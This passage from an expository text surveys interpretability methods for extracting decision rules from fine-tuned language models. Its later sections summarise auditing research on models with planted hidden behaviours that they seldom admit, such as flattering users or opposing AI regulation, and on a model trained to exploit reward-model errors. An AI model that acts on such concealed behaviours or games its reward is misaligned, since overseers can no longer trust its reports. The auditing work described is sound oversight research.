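3. Find the weights w and the constant b that best predict the labels with the formula below.
4. Test the probe on claims it hasn't seen.

probability of "late" = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

This is logistic regression, the method RLIE used to weight its rules. The term w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight.

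If the probe does well on new claims, the activations contain information about lateness, but the model may not use it. The dates are in the text of the claim, and a model's activations retain much of what it reads, whether or not it affects the answer. In the welfare-benefit experiment, the networks whose decisions hardly depended on distance still received it as an input, so a probe on their first layer could probably have detected it. An analyst who relied on that probe would have wrongly included distance in the extracted rule.

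### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself, relying little on what the model has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. They studied ELMo, an early language model, using probes that label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

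A control task tests how much a probe can learn by itself. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, so "dog" might always count as a preposition and "the" as a plural noun. Because the tags are random, ELMo would not have learned to represent them, and a probe can get them right only by memorising which tag goes with which word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

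| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (the kind described above) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe's accuracy is almost no evidence about ELMo, because the same probe could learn arbitrary tags nearly as well. Shrinking it to ten hidden units lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points and made it much more selective. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising the word itself, which is easier there. An accuracy in the high nineties means little without a comparison, because a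 linear probe reached 96.3% even on a network with untrained upper layers.

The insurer's analyst could build a control task by labelling each garage "late" or "on time" at random and training a probe to predict the label from the activations. If this probe succeeds, it can memorise garages, so her real probe may have learned that one garage's customers tend to file late, rather than using the dates.

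Control tasks can mislead, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, still presents them as the baseline for judging a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe, which scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other evidence indicated that it was the most selective. The paper attributes the discrepancy to the method's assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone, which need not be true.

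### Changing the activations

To find out whether the model uses a concept, the analyst has to change the model's activations as it runs and see whether the decision changes. Researchers call this an intervention. A common form replaces one activation with its average over many inputs, which removes any information it carried about the current case. If the model then stops refusing late claims but otherwise decides as before, the activation probably contributed to a rule about lateness.

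An intervention that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same concept in several places, and removing one copy leaves the others. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore argues that removing a single direction in the activations doesn't test whether the model needs the concept. The analyst should train a new probe after the removal and check that it can no longer find lateness.

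*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) introduces MechaRule, a method that combines interventions with rule extraction. MechaRule first has a language model propose conditions that might separate a model's successes from its failures, such as "first operand divisible by 3" for arithmetic. It then switches off groups of activations, splits in half any group that seems to matter, and repeats this until it reaches single activations, which the researchers call neurons. Finally, it fits an if-then rule to each neuron to predict which inputs will have a different outcome when that neuron is switched off.

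The researchers tested this on sums with numbers up to 299. Qwen2-7B got 72% of the sums right, and MechaRule found 135 influential neurons in it. For 114 of them, the fitted rule predicted well which new sums switching the neuron off would matter for. For every sum the model had got right, switching off at least one of the 135 neurons made the answer wrong, and for 73% of the sums it had got wrong, switching one off made the answer right.

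MechaRule saves a great deal of computation but can miss many relevant neurons. On one part of Qwen2-7B, an exhaustive search found 160 neurons that could make a correct answer wrong. MechaRule found 120 of these, including all 48 of the strongest, with about 2% of the tests. It found only 11 of the 168 neurons that could correct a wrong answer. As a check, the researchers shuffled the outcomes before extracting the initial rules, and the number of neurons with a good rule fell from 399 to 124 across all their experiments. Real initial rules therefore help to locate these neurons, but a fair number of neurons appear to have a good rule even without them.

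These rules describe when a part of the model affects its decisions, but not how the model makes them. An insurer could learn that a certain neuron affects refusals of claims with foreign invoices, but would still have to work out what criterion the model applies to those claims.

### Testing a concept's influence

Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, measures how strongly a chosen concept pushes the model towards a decision. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) developed it for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, but the mathematics applies to any neural network. The analyst collects examples of the concept, such as 30 late claims, and a set of random claims, then trains a linear classifier to distinguish the model's activations on the two sets, as for a probe. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, give the concept activation vector v,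 a direction in the activations that leads from ordinary claims towards late ones.

The sensitivity score then measures what happens to the model's score for a decision, here "refuse", if the activations move slightly in that direction:

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [score(h + εv) − score(h)] / ε = ∇score(h) · v

Here h is the activations of claim x, and ∇score(h) is the gradient, which gives the change in score per unit change in each activation. Suppose there are two activations, the gradient is (0.4, −0.2) and v is (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08, so moving this claim's activations towards "late" would make refusal slightly more likely.

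The TCAV score is the share of refused claims for which S is positive. *α-TCAV* (2026) explains that a score near 1 indicates a mostly positive influence, a score near 0 a mostly negative one, and a score of 0.5 no particular influence. The score depends only on the sign of S, so a concept with a slight positive influence on every refusal gets the same score as one that decides them all.

Any set of examples, even a random one, yields some vector. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector typically 500 times, with a different random comparison set each time, and discard the concept unless the scores differ consistently from 0.5.

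They tested TCAV by printing captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and training four networks, varying how often the caption matched the picture. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both, and its accuracy on photographs without captions showed roughly which it had learned. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. For comparison, 50 people looked at heat maps of the pixels that had influenced the networks, a popular kind of explanation. They correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

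Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from scans, on a scale from 0 to 4. For the most severe grade, TCAV scores were high for signs that doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, they were also fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2, and the model often graded mild cases (grade 1) as moderate (grade 2). The doctor the researchers consulted wanted to tell the model to give this sign less weight in mild cases. The doctor's knowledge was needed to see from the TCAV scores that the model departed from medical practice.

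A medical school or an insurer could use the same test on concepts it hopes are irrelevant, such as foreign surnames. But the result depends on how the analyst computes the vector. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) constructed a case in which the model was insensitive to a concept, so the correct score was 0.5. The commonly used vectors, taken from a classifier's weights, gave a different score in two of the three networks tested, while vectors computed by another method gave exactly 0.5 in all three. The paper concludes that the usual vectors can produce arbitrary scores. Averaging the scores over several runs, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes, reduces the variation due to the random examples, but it would not correct a vector that consistently points the wrong way.

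### Concepts nobody named in advance

Probes and TCAV can only test concepts that the analyst has thought of, and an institution's unwritten habits are exactly the ones she may not think of. Sparse autoencoders search for concepts without a list. They rest on the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has activations at any one layer, by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few of them at a time. The autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rewrite the activations h as a combination of a few such directions, called features:

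z = f(W₁h + b₁)  ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The list z contains the strength of each feature, usually for tens of thousands of features. The function f sets most of them to zero, the columns of W₂ are the directions, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ|zⱼ|

The first part penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The analyst then reads the texts that activate a feature and names the feature, or uses a language model to do this. In principle, she could discover that the claims model has a feature for floods.

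Recent experiments cast doubt on whether such features are the model's own concepts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. When they trained two versions of a 131,000-feature autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both. They advise treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

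Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, an old and small model, and counted how often each feature reappeared. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average rate was about 75%. This figure isn't comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, because the two studies used different models, autoencoder sizes and ways of matching features. Removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial details such as punctuation and fragments of words. An analyst can therefore train several autoencoders and keep the features that recur, though this takes more computation.

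A feature can be stable, however, without being a concept the model uses, and the usual tests may not reveal the difference. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four leading autoencoder designs each reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of their variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. This is a problem for an institution, which most needs help finding conditions that rarely decide a case, such as imputability in tort law.

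Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at or near random values, using activations from real language models, where the true features are unknown. The restricted versions scored 0.87 against the ordinary ones' 0.90 for how well a language model could describe their features, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's output. A readable label on a feature is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder learned anything in training.

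An analyst who can already name a concept does better with a plain probe than with sparse features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which probes built from sparse features did worse than plain logistic regression, including when examples were few or some were mislabeled.

### From neurons to rules

To turn a list of concepts into a rule, something must specify how they combine. In *NEUROLOGIC*, Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) built rules directly from neurons in a small fine-tuned model that sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. For each neuron and each emotion, they found the threshold that best separated tweets with that emotion from the rest, and counted the neuron as on when it was above that threshold. They kept the 15 best neurons per emotion and fitted a decision tree to the on-off patterns.

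The 114 rules from the model's last layer were 80.58% accurate, compared with 80.59% for the model itself. Each rule had four or five conditions, and every condition referred to a neuron, which no caseworker can observe. Geng and colleagues then translated the neurons into words by masking words in a tweet and checking which ones switched a rule off. For sadness, they obtained a sensible list that included "sad", "lost" and "nightmare". Used as a rule for finding sad tweets, these keywords had an F1 score of only 0.499, though a standard dictionary of emotional words scored 0.297. Translating the rules into words that people could look for lost much of their performance.

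### J-Miner

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, take names for the internal signals from the model's own vocabulary. Their method is aimed directly at language models fine-tuned to give one of a few verdicts. Their main experiments used Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 0.8 billion weights. They fine-tuned a copy of it for each task with an adapter, merged the adapter into the weights, and then left the model unchanged. J-Miner proceeds as follows:

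1. **Translate activations into words.** A language model's last step turns its final activations into a score for every entry in its vocabulary. A technique called the Jacobian lens applies this step to earlier layers, after multiplying the activations by a matrix that estimates how a change at that layer would affect the final one. The researchers computed the matrix from 1,000 passages of Wikipedia. J-Miner reads ten layers, from just past the middle of the network to its end, and records the three highest-scoring entries at every token.
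2. **Turn them into signals.** Each recorded word becomes a signal, which is on if the word appears at any token in any of these layers. J-Miner excludes the names of the verdicts, such as "toxic", which would give the answer away.
3. **Rank the signals.** It drops signals that are on in fewer than 3% of texts and ranks the rest by Δ, the difference between how often a signal is on when the model gives one verdict and how often it is on when the model gives the other.
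4. **Keep the top K** and discard the others.
5. **Fit a rule.** This is either a Boolean rule, which joins up to five signals with "and", "or" and "not", or a scorecard, which adds a weight for each signal that is on to a constant and answers yes if the total is above zero.

The ranking puts the best single signal first. Suppose that a signal is on in 80% of the texts that the model marks as spam and in 10% of the others. The rule "spam if the signal is on" matches the model on 80% of the first group and 90% of the second, an average of 85%. In general, the best rule with one signal averages ½ + Δ/2, where Δ is the gap between the two rates (here 0.7), so a larger gap means a better rule. The top 16 signals may not be the best set of 16, since several may carry the same information. Gao and colleagues proved that finding the smallest sufficient set is computationally intractable in general.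 For pairs, they could try every combination, and the best pair was only one point better than J-Miner's top two on new texts.

The table gives each rule's fidelity to the fine-tuned model on new texts. The last column shows the fidelity of a scorecard that Gao and colleagues built the same way from 16 words that appear in the texts.

| Task | One signal | Boolean rule | Scorecard, 16 signals | Scorecard, 16 words |
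|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 95.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Formal or informal | 83.3% | 94.0% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| Toxic comments | 77.8% | 89.5% | 90.5% | 61.0% |
| Film reviews | 76.0% | 83.3% | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 69.8% | 81.8% | 84.3% | 62.3% |
| Sarcastic headlines | 58.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% | 66.3% |
| Average | 76.7% | 86.0% | 88.8% | 71.7% |

Always giving the more common verdict would score between 50% and 57%, so one signal is nearly enough for spam but almost useless for sarcasm. Sarcasm in a headline probably comes from how its parts clash, which a list of on-or-off signals can't capture. Expanding the list to 64 signals raised fidelity on sarcasm to 82.8%, but few people could take in a scorecard that long. On a hate speech task with three possible verdicts, the 16 signals from inside the model reached 66.0%, barely better than the 65.3% reached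 by the 16 words.

The scorecards agreed with the datasets' own labels on 86% of texts, compared with 92% for the models. Replacing the model with its readable rule would lower accuracy by about six points on average, and by 15 on sarcasm.

The model and the label usually agree, so a rule could score well by predicting the labels without capturing anything peculiar to the model. Gao and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 281 texts on which the models disagreed with the labels. The scorecards matched the models on 66.2% of these texts, while the word-based rules matched them on 50.9%, about chance. This is the paper's best evidence that the signals capture some behavior specific to the model. But the scorecards missed a third of the cases an auditor would most want explained, a weakness Lal and Mithal also found in their trees.

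In a second comparison, the researchers kept the same signals but fitted the weights to the datasets' labels instead of the model's verdicts. This version still matched the model's verdicts on 63.7% of the 281 texts. Most of the scorecards' ability to predict the model's mistakes therefore comes from the signals, which already reflect how the model processes a text, rather than from the weights.

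The signals might merely reflect a verdict the model has already reached, with words like "happy" appearing in its activations because it has decided that a review is positive. To address this, Gao and colleagues read only the earliest of the ten layers. For tweets, film reviews and toxic comments, scorecards from that layer alone reached 83% to 89%. At the same layer, the lens, applied where the model gives its answer, matched the final verdict only 55% to 60% of the time. The signals were therefore available before the verdict had formed at that position. The model might still have formed an early judgement at the tokens of the text itself.

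### "The 1st twilight is soooo bad"

One of the tweets in the sentiment data reads "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", and the model classified it as "negative". J-Miner's signals for this tweet included "bad" and "worse", which have negative weights in the scorecard, and "amazing", which has a positive one. The total was −2.255, which corresponds to a probability of about 9% for "positive" on the logistic scale used to fit the scorecard, so the scorecard also classified the tweet as "negative". The Boolean rule gives the same result because it allows "positive" only if "bad" and "worse" are both off.

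A reader would find nothing amazing in the tweet, but the lens produced that signal at the token "soooo". This is plausibly because drawn-out words often come before strong praise, so the model's activations resemble those for enthusiasm until it reaches "bad". If so, the signal marks intensity more than approval, and its weight is positive because people who write like this are more often pleased.

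Such mismatches are the norm. Across the six tasks, the text contained the signal's name on only 9.8% of the occasions when a signal was on, ranging from 1.5% for toxic comments to 27% for formality. When Gao and colleagues refitted the scorecards using only the occasions when the name was absent, fidelity was practically unchanged at 88.6%, but it fell to 63.3% when they used only those when the name was present. A clerk who read "positive unless bad or worse" and searched for those words would be applying a different and much poorer rule. "Not bad" in such a rule means that "bad" was not among the top three entries at any token, not that the text is favourable.

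Some of the signals come from tokens that a human reader would see as meaningless, such as full stops. When the researchers ignored every token without a letter or digit, fidelity fell from 84.3% to 80.5% for tweets and from 90.5% to 84.7% for toxic comments.

### Deleting words

A signal could be on for reasons unrelated to the verdict. To test this, Gao and colleagues took the signal that contributed most to the scorecard's total for a text and deleted the words where the lens had detected it. If the signal counted towards "toxic", deleting those words should move the model's score towards "non-toxic". For comparison, they also deleted the same number of random words from the original text.

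In one comment, the "hate" signal was active on the words "dark" and "shameless". Deleting both words changed the model's output from a clear "toxic" (a margin of +7.00 between its two scores) to a clear "non-toxic" (−6.13). Deleting two randomly chosen words, "won" and "best", did not change the classification.

Across all six tasks, the targeted deletions moved the model in the predicted direction 12.45 percentage points more often than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear on every task. The predictions were still not very good in absolute terms, as the targeted deletions succeeded about 61% of the time and the random ones 48%. The test excluded texts for which the deletion would have been too large or otherwise unsuitable, including nearly two-thirds of the toxic comments. The researchers point out that deleting a word can change several signals at once, so the experiment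 shows that the words matter to the model but does not show that a particular signal does. Intervening on the activations, as MechaRule does, would test this more directly.

### When the rule runs without the model

J-Miner's rule needs the fine-tuned model, since only that model produces the signals. Gao and colleagues tried to remove this dependence by training a much smaller language model, with 33 million parameters, to predict from the text which of the 16 signals would be on. They then applied the original scorecard, with its weights unchanged, to these predictions.

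| Source of the signals | Fidelity of the verdicts | Match with the model's signals (F1) | Texts with all 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 88.8% | – | – |
| Small reader trained on the signals | 91.1% | 0.686 | 18.4% |
| Small reader trained on signals and verdicts | 93.3% | 0.655 | 17.1% |

The scorecard agreed with the model's verdicts more often when it received the wrong signals. On average, the first reader got 3.7 of the 16 signals wrong and the second got 4.2 wrong. When their errors changed the scorecard's total, they moved it towards the model's verdict 86% of the time for the first reader and 91% for the second. For the tweet about *Twilight*, the first reader left out "amazing" and switched on seven additional negative signals, which lowered the total from −2.255 to −8.782.

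The readers had evidently detected the general meaning of each text and set the signals to fit it. The most extreme example was sarcasm, where fidelity rose from 75.0% to 89.3% with the second reader, while the match with the model's signals was only 0.363. The scorecard had come to serve almost no purpose, since a version of the small model that gave its verdict directly, with no signals or scorecard, averaged 92.8% over the six tasks and was not statistically different from the second reader on any of them.

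An institution that looked only at fidelity would choose the second reader and then explain each decision using signals that the fine-tuned model may never have produced. This is the clearest case so far of higher fidelity coming with lower faithfulness. Anyone who replaces part of an extracted rule with a more convenient component should check the intermediate steps as well as the verdicts.

### From benchmarks to case files

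The choice of lens made little difference to the scores. On four of the tasks, J-Miner's scorecards averaged 89.9%, compared with 90.8% for scorecards built from a simpler lens and 91.7% for those built from sparse autoencoders trained for each task. Sparse features can predict a model's verdicts well, despite doubts about whether they are its real concepts. Gao and colleagues preferred the Jacobian lens because its signals have readable names. Of its 64 signals, 63 were complete English words, compared with 24 for the simpler lens. The simpler lens's other signals included fragments such as "pekt" and words in other scripts. The Jacobian lens's names are often misleading, though, which reduces this advantage.

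The texts and labels came from public datasets, not from an institution's files. Nobody had planted a rule, so there was no correct answer to compare the scorecards with. The models were also small. Gao and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with five other models, and the 16-signal scorecards reached between 77% and 95% fidelity. As the Qwen models grew from 0.8 to 2 and then 4 billion weights, fidelity on tweets fell from 84.3% to 82.2% and then 78.0%, but it did not fall in this way on toxic comments or film reviews. Bridgewater's model is far larger, with 235 billion weights.

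Document length may be a greater obstacle than size. J-Miner counts a signal as on if it appears at any token, which suits a tweet. In a 40-page claim file, most signals would probably appear somewhere, so few would distinguish one file from another. An analyst would have to divide the file into passages and record which signals appeared in each. She could then read the passages where an influential signal appeared, using its printed name only as a hint about where to start, and write down what they had in common as a criterion in her own words. That criterion would be a hypothesis to test on new claims.

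## Reading what fine-tuning changed

A model fine-tuned on an insurer's past claims decisions still has the English, arithmetic and general knowledge of insurance that the base model had. A rule extracted from its answers or activations mixes this knowledge with what it learned from the decisions. Several methods therefore compare the fine-tuned model with the base model and describe only the difference, which is the institution's contribution. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on planted behaviours, such as favouring one topic, and sometimes on models that other people had published. None of the studies below uses an institution's casework.

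### Activations before and after

The simplest comparison runs the same text through both models and subtracts one set of activations from the other:

δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(base)

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this at the middle layer for the first five tokens of 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They averaged δ at each of the five positions and turned the averages into words in two ways. First, they ranked the entries in the model's vocabulary by how well each matched the averaged δ, much as J-Miner's lens does with ordinary activations. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top-ranked words included "stocks" and "investments". Second, they added a multiple of the averaged δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered everyday requests, which exaggerates whatever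 the training added. When they asked the same model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer began "Triple the risk to make returns?"

The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven base models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They gave the results to GPT-5, which could also question both versions of each model, and asked it to work out the purpose of the training. It identified the broad purpose more than twice as well as when it could only ask questions, and specific details over 30 times better. It did less well on a model trained on documents full of false facts about baking, where it scored 3 out of 5 for concluding that the training was about technical cookery.

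Minder and colleagues suspect the trace is a form of overfitting caused by training texts that all share one subject. Removing the trace made the models worse on their training data and better on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly prevented the trace from forming.

A model trained only on claims would probably show a strong trace, with words such as "policy" and "damage" at the top of the list, but the insurer already knows that its model deals with claims. A decision rule makes the model treat some claims differently from others, but an average over unrelated texts keeps only what is the same across those texts. An analyst could average δ separately over late and punctual claims and compare the results, though that would be a new experiment.

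Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, describe the difference in a form that varies with the text. Each layer of a language model includes a block called an MLP, which processes every token separately. They trained a small network T, a transcoder, to supply what fine-tuning had added to each block:

MLP(base)(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP(fine-tuned)(x)

T(x) = W₂·max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂

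Like a sparse autoencoder, T is trained to keep most of its features at zero, but each feature represents a piece of computation that fine-tuning introduced. Despite the paper's title, T is not a LoRA adapter. The change made by fine-tuning is easier to break into features than the whole block. On average, between 0.1 and 10 features were active per token and layer, compared with 20 to 200 when researchers reconstruct the whole block.

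Hu and colleagues compared a mathematics model with a version of it that other developers had trained to reason at length before answering. When T replaced the real changes to the MLPs, the model typically kept 50–90% of the accuracy it had gained from that training. A language model sorted a sample of 7,000 features by the texts that activated them. About 48% concerned general language, 37% concerned mathematics, science or code, and 8.6% concerned reasoning habits, such as going back over an assumption. The researchers traced the habit of writing "wait" and reconsidering to about 5,600 features. Removing these features more than halved the length of the answers without reducing accuracy on three of four tests.

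This is closer to a decision rule, because a feature that became active when damage predated the policy, and that made "refuse" more likely, would give both a condition and its effect. But a single verbal habit involved 5,600 features, far too many to read as a rule. The method also leaves out changes to attention, the part of a model that moves information between tokens. A rule that compares the date on an invoice with the date on a policy probably depends on attention too.

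### Activation oracles

Sorting thousands of features is slow work, and an analyst might prefer to ask questions about the activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer such questions. An activation oracle is a copy of the base model with its own adapter. Its prompt contains some placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, a program adds an activation v from the model under examination to the oracle's own activation h:

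h′ = h + ‖h‖·v/‖v‖

Dividing by ‖v‖, the length of the vector v, brings activations from different sources to the same scale, so an oracle can also take the difference δ as input. But the division discards the length of δ, so the oracle receives only the direction in which fine-tuning moved the activations. How far they moved would matter to anyone trying to learn how heavily a model weighs a fact.

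Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples. Some asked about the instructions a model had been following, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some required the oracle to predict the words before or after the activations. All the activations came from base models, yet the oracles also worked on fine-tuned ones. One test used models trained to give hints for a word without naming it, as in a guessing game. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading activations. In another test, the oracle received δ from models trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice mixed with ordinary conversation. It did about as well as Minder and colleagues' method. Naming the general subject earned 2 points out of 5, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure whether there was anything more to find in most of these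 models.

An insurer is safer training the oracle on the base model and then applying it to the fine-tuned model than training it on the fine-tuned model itself. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, compared these approaches in the guessing game, using models that had trained only on the game and gave hints freely. An oracle trained on the base model named the right word in 94% of cases. (This isn't comparable with the 21% from Karvonen and colleagues, who used different models and prompts.) Oracles trained on a model with a different word succeeded in 71% of cases, and those trained on a model with the same word in only 35%. Probes could still detect the word inside the failing oracles, so the information was present but didn't reach their answers. This may be because a word in the background of every training example never helps to tell one correct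 answer from another, so the oracle learns to leave it out. The same could happen with an insurer's most pervasive habits, which would also be in the background of every example.

Oracles also invent details and give vague answers. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues reduced both problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), mainly by writing better training questions and supplying activations from five neighbouring layers at once. On a new set of tests where chance is 0, their oracle scored 0.435 and the original design scored 0.244. Their oracle still often makes things up, but repeating a question helps identify the correct answers. In the guessing game, 46.6% of all answers were right, compared with 94.3% when at least eight of ten attempts agreed. Only 19.4% of the items reached that level of agreement.

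Bauer and colleagues describe another difficulty, which repetition doesn't solve. An oracle can reconstruct the text from the activations and base its answer on the text. If it reports that a claim is late, it may only have recovered the dates in the file, in which case the analyst learns no more than she would from a successful probe.

### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Instead of examining activations one text at a time, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained changed models to describe their own changes. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, needs a large supply of changes whose correct descriptions are known:

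1. **Make the changes.** The researchers chose 4,760 topics and trained a small adapter for each. With the adapter attached, the base model keeps referring to the topic, but only if the user's message begins with a code containing three particular digits.
2. **Train one describing adapter.** They attached a further adapter, A, to 4,660 of these changed models. The prompt was always "What topic have you been trained on?", and training adjusted A to make the right answer more likely.
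3. **Test it** on the 100 changed models they had held back.

Training minimises this loss:

loss(A) = (1/n)·Σᵢ ℓ(Mᵢ ⊕ A, q, yᵢ)

ℓ(M, q, y) = −Σₜ log P_M(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Mᵢ ⊕ A is the i-th changed model with A attached, q is the question, yᵢ is the correct description, and yₜ is the t-th token of a description. If a description has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, ℓ is 0.69 + 0.22 = 0.91. It approaches zero as both probabilities approach 1. The question and A are the same for every model, so only the changed weights can make the answers differ.

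A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. On Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, answers given with the describing adapter averaged 4.76. The changed models' answers to the same question without the adapter averaged 1.21, and guesses at the topic based on their answers to 20 varied questions averaged 1.38.

Goel and colleagues repeated the procedure with models that were each trained on 100 invented news stories expanding on one headline. The describing adapter had to state that headline. The researchers then swapped the two describing adapters.

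| Describing adapter | Score on topics | Score on headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter was almost useless on the other kind of change, which Goel and colleagues attribute to a small training set with little variety. An adapter trained to report topics can't be expected to report how an insurer decides claims.

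Another of their experiments tested something closer to a decision rule. They trained a describing adapter to report the three digits that switched the behaviour on, instead of the topic. It got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five base models, which is about what guessing would achieve with 1,000 possible codes. They suggest that finding what a program can output may be easier than finding the input that produces a particular output. An insurer has the harder problem, because it already knows that its model's outputs are "pay" and "refuse" and wants to find the conditions that lead to each.

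A random code is an extreme case, because nothing in the base model's general knowledge makes 432 more likely than 433. A deadline of 30 days is much easier to guess than one of 31, so an adapter's report of "30 days" might be a guess based on general knowledge of insurance.

### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, addressed the lack of variety by building nearly 700 fine-tuned models in eight categories, including models that had odd habits, acted as a particular character, or behaved differently only on one kind of task. They also used larger base models, with up to 70 billion weights, and added a final training stage that taught the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to inaccurate ones.

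Shenoy and colleagues tested introspection adapters mainly on *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark created to compare tools of this kind. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. The models seldom report these behaviours when asked. A language model acting as investigator questions each model with the help of one tool, then submits ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeds if another language model judges any guess to be right. The investigator succeeded 59% of the time with an introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads activations.

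Sheshadri and colleagues' own results suggest a smaller lead. In their tests, an investigator succeeded 58.0% of the time with a tool that needs no access to the weights, and 35.5% of the time with no special tool. The tool uses a helper model to write the beginnings of many different texts, which the model under examination then continues. An institution that can only query its model therefore loses little on this benchmark.

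In AuditBench, half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from examples of it. The models trained on documents were easier to investigate. Tools that read activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of these models, but made hardly any difference on models trained on examples. A decision record consists of examples, so a claims model will probably be one of the harder ones to investigate.

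Introspection adapters work better on larger models. On new behaviours from familiar categories, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7% for a model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size. Training on more categories of behaviour also helped. With seven categories instead of one, correct reports on familiar categories rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, they rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then stopped improving.

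Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that part of the problem is that the adapter soon memorises its 520 training models. They created extra models by averaging the weights of two existing ones, which gives a model with something of both behaviours, and wrote a combined description for each. This raised the share of correct reports on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%, which implies an increase from about 15% to about 20%. These figures are much lower than 59% because they count single reports, without an investigator or ten guesses.

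A casework model will have learned many habits at once, and Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on one model of this kind. Other researchers had trained the model to exploit errors in a reward model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training, and the test covered 52 behaviours that do this. Over 100 general questions, the model reported 16 of the 52 with the adapter and 2 without it. It had never been trained directly in one of the 16, but had picked it up from the others. The reports never mentioned the objective that united the behaviours, which was to get high scores from the reward model. An insurer might similarly learn that its model pays small claims quickly, favours long-standing customers and overlooks missing receipts in December, without learning that all three come from a policy of retaining customers.

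Some of those reports might also be false, because Shenoy and colleagues found that the adapters often report behaviours from their own training that the model doesn't have. Asking about one specific behaviour at a time may be more reliable. An adapter also trained on such questions was right more than 90% of the time about whether a model had a given behaviour. But telling a 30-day deadline from a 45-day one is probably harder than telling one odd behaviour from another.

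### Changes that nobody chose

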